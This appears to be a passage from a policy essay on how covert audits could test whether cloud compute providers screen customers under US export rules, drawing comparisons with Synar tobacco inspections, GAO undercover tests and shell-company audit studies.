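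An audit round finished before February 17, 2027, the licence deadline for existing services, would not be a true baseline either. Since the rule took effect, it has applied to new services and providers have been adjusting to it.

BIS could also lower the threshold after it reads the public comments, for instance from 12 million to 6 million TPP. A provider with 500 H100s can't reach the present threshold on its own but would pass the lower one. Researchers could then compare such providers with smaller ones that stayed below the new threshold, if there were enough of each.

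Congress could also change the law through the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS wider power to regulate remote access to controlled technology. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill had passed the House of Representatives by March 2026 but was not yet law. BIS would probably need to write new regulations to use that power, which might leave time for a baseline audit. But BIS could again publish a rule with immediate effect, so it would be safer to run audits every year than to wait for an announcement.

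### Would a reminder be enough?

A government could try explaining an existing rule before writing another, and an audit could test whether this works. BIS could send a letter to 150 of 300 providers, chosen at random, explaining how to establish where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A few weeks later, researchers would begin sending two enquiries to each of the 300 providers. If 45 percent of enquiries to providers that got the letter led to a request for ownership documents, compared with 30 percent for the other providers, the letter's effect would be 15 percentage points. A study of this size could detect an effect as small as about 13 points.

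The other 150 providers would get the letter after the test, so none would go without the information for long. Firms might share the information with one another, which would make the letter's effect look smaller. They might also guess that a test was coming, which would make the effect look larger.

A letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would test official guidance better than the customers' emails in the finance studies, but it would also carry an implied threat because BIS can restrict a firm's access to chips. A trade association could send the same text to a third group of providers to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the threat. With 100 providers in each group, however, the study would detect only large differences.

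If the letter worked, a later round of audits could show whether the effect lasted. If it made no difference, and the study was precise enough to rule out a useful effect, the government would have a stronger case for inspections or penalties.

### Tobacco inspections under the Synar Amendment

The United States has long used covert tests to supervise tobacco shops. The Synar Amendment, a 1992 federal law, requires every state to arrange random, unannounced inspections each year in which young people try to buy tobacco. If more than 20 percent of shops sell to them, the state risks losing part of a federal grant (originally 40 percent).

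The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs the programme. The national violation rate fell from 40.1 percent in the 1997 fiscal year to 8.5 percent in 2011, then rose slightly to 9.6 percent in 2018, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. More recent state figures differ widely. Indiana's rate fell from 14.5 percent in 2024 to 10.5 percent in 2025, according to Prevention Insights' *Tobacco product sales to underage Hoosiers hit 12-year low in 2025* (2026). North Dakota's rate rose from 5.7 percent in 2020 to 14.9 percent in 2021 and was 16.6 percent in 2024, according to North Dakota HHS's *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025*.

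The inspections probably contributed to the long national fall, but every state had to run them, so there was no group without them for comparison. In a 2009 study cited by SAMHSA, which controlled for prices, media campaigns and smoking restrictions, each 1 percent increase in shops' compliance was associated with 2 percent lower odds of daily smoking among young people. This kind of comparison cannot prove SAMHSA's claim that enforcement was "directly responsible" for part of the decline in youth smoking.

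The results had consequences mainly for states rather than shops. In 2001, Wisconsin was the only state to miss its negotiated target, and it agreed to spend another $3,012,615 on enforcement to avoid the penalty, according to SAMHSA's *Fewer Retailers Sell Cigarettes to Youth*. State of Oklahoma's *Oklahoma's continued success in curbing retailers selling tobacco to underage youth* (2025) reports a compliance rate of 87.7 percent, above the 80 percent that the state needs for its full grant.

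States can also punish the shops themselves. The Oregon Health Authority fines shops that sell to its underage inspectors, and in 2025 it inspected 99.9 percent of state-licensed retailers. The violation rate fell from 14 to 11 percent in a year. North Dakota describes its Synar survey as a compliance check, not enforcement. An academic audit of compute providers would have to work like North Dakota's survey, because the researchers would keep firms' names secret.

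When an audit runs for years, changing the buyers makes its results harder to compare over time. The California Department of Public Health (2025) used buyers aged 15 and 16 until 2018, then buyers aged 18 to 20, and since 2024 a mixture aged 16 to 20. A shop assistant may find it harder to spot a 20-year-old than a 15-year-old, so a change in California's rate could come from the buyers rather than the shops. A compute audit should therefore keep at least one buyer profile the same in every round.

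Copying the 20 percent limit would be a mistake, because one large sale of computing power could do far more harm than one illegal cigarette sale. Halving illegal cigarette sales is worthwhile even if a determined teenager can still find a shop. But at a 20 percent failure rate, a buyer who tried ten computing providers would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one unscreened offer. A published limit might also encourage providers to request a passport in every first email and then never look at it.

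### Undercover tests by the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, runs much smaller covert tests. For *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), GAO investigators applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of 20 invented people. Eighteen still had coverage in September 2025, costing the government more than $10,000 a month. GAO warns that these results "cannot be generalized" to all applicants, so they show that the checks can fail but not how often.

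GAO has also tested controls on purchases of radioactive materials, and in one round found them effective in two of three cases. In a later round, investigators posing as authorised companies placed three orders, and only one seller refused, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. These results do not show that controls had weakened, because each round had only three cases and the two rounds tested different procedures.

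After the later test, GAO asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates these materials, to make sellers confirm buyers' licences with the authorities. The NRC agreed, but in March 2024 its commissioners could not reach a decision on the necessary rule. The recommendation was still open in March 2026, according to the page for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). In *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), GAO counted 18 recommendations it had made to the NRC over a decade, more than half of which the agency had not carried out, and asked Congress for help.

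The NRC responded to the test by reminding licence holders of their duties. But it sent the reminders to licence holders generally rather than to a randomly chosen group, so nobody can tell whether they made sellers more careful.

A covert test may also reveal a gap in the law. In GAO's *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), investigators bought sensitive military and dual-use goods from American companies and found that few rules restricted such sales inside the country, so punishing the sellers would not have addressed the problem. If an audit found that many providers offered compute below the export threshold without screening customers, those providers might all be obeying the law, and the government would have to decide whether to change it.

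### Did the shell-company findings change policy?

Changes in the law are hard to trace to the shell-company audits. The FATF revised its standards in February 2012, seven months before the first Global Shell Games report. Britain, the EU and the United States later passed new laws on company ownership, but leaks such as the Panama Papers had also created pressure for reform. The United States has since exempted its own companies from reporting.

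The audits offer better evidence on whether changing the law changed behaviour. Findley and colleagues compare the results with a database of financial-secrecy and money-laundering laws in 61 countries and territories from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the places with the weakest laws scored better than most of those with the strictest laws had in 1990. In the database, ownership reforms appear to surge in 2012 and 2013, between the two rounds of the audit, but the second round found no fall in unscreened offers.

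Findley and colleagues call this "something of a crude 'before and after' picture", and they are right to be cautious, because the firms changed between rounds and the legal database stops five years before the second round. A difference-in-differences study would test whether unscreened offers fell further in countries that tightened their laws than in countries that didn't. The 2022 paper compares only the 2010 laws with the first round's results.

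Some of the FATF's own leaders had become just as pessimistic. Findley and colleagues quote its executive secretary, David Lewis, as saying in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate". In 2021 its president, Marcus Pleyer, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers checked that forms were correct but didn't focus on real risks. The audits found much the same, but a run of scandals at large banks could have been enough to convince both men.

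### What an audit cannot see

An audit of compute providers would not measure how much misuse occurs, because researchers observe only the buyers they send, and those buyers don't intend to misuse the compute. If 10 percent of providers offer compute without screening the buyer, there might be hundreds of restricted companies renting from them or none at all.

The audit also would not show whether a provider catches misuse later. Heim and colleagues describe how providers could use information they mostly already have to estimate how much computing a customer has used and whether the customer is training a large model. A provider that asks nothing at sign-up might still notice a big training run and investigate. A tester who rents one chip for two hours uses too little computing to test this kind of monitoring.

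Even a correctly identified buyer may misuse the chips or rent them to somebody else. Under the November rule, a provider may also have to know what a customer is doing, because the licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. An audit can count how many providers ask about the intended use, but not how many would recognise a false answer.

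Governments have other tools that cover some of these gaps.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit experiment | How providers treat an unknown buyer | Sees little after the first reply or small purchase |
| Inspection | Equipment, contracts and identity files | Needs legal access and trained staff |
| Mandatory reporting | Real customers and how much they use | Relies on accurate names and honest reports |
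| Investigation | Who used the chips in a particular case | Starts from a lead, so it gives no overall rate |

BIS already inspects foreign buyers before it grants some export licences and after some goods arrive, according to the Commerce Department's internal watchdog (Commerce OIG, 2026). An inspector can confirm that chips are in the right building but can't see who is using them remotely, so an inspection meant to find out would have to include customer files. Staffing may also be a problem. In a review of firearms exports, GAO warned that BIS's checks could be inconsistent around the world because it had no staff dedicated to them.

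Mandatory reporting covers real customers on a scale no audit could match, but American law may limit what the government can demand. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the government can probably require objective figures, such as processing power used or training time. Demands for encrypted customer data, or for a provider's opinion of what a model could do, are more likely to violate constitutional protections for privacy and speech. The 2024 draft would have had this problem, because it based the reporting duty on what a model could do without explaining how to judge that.

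An audit could also check whether the screening conditions in recent export licences lead firms to screen more, if enough firms have accepted those conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes them.

Unlike academic researchers, investigators can trace money, read private messages and question staff. This lets them find the person behind a shell company, but each case takes a lot of work.

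An audit would be most informative alongside inspections. A regulator could pick providers at random, without asking the researchers to name any, and inspect their files on new customers. Suppose 30 percent of the audit's enquiries led to unscreened offers, but inspectors found that only 10 percent of the files lacked proof of ownership. Providers would then seem to make many of their checks between the first email and the contract, and a rule requiring proof at the first enquiry would achieve less than a regulator would expect from the audit alone.
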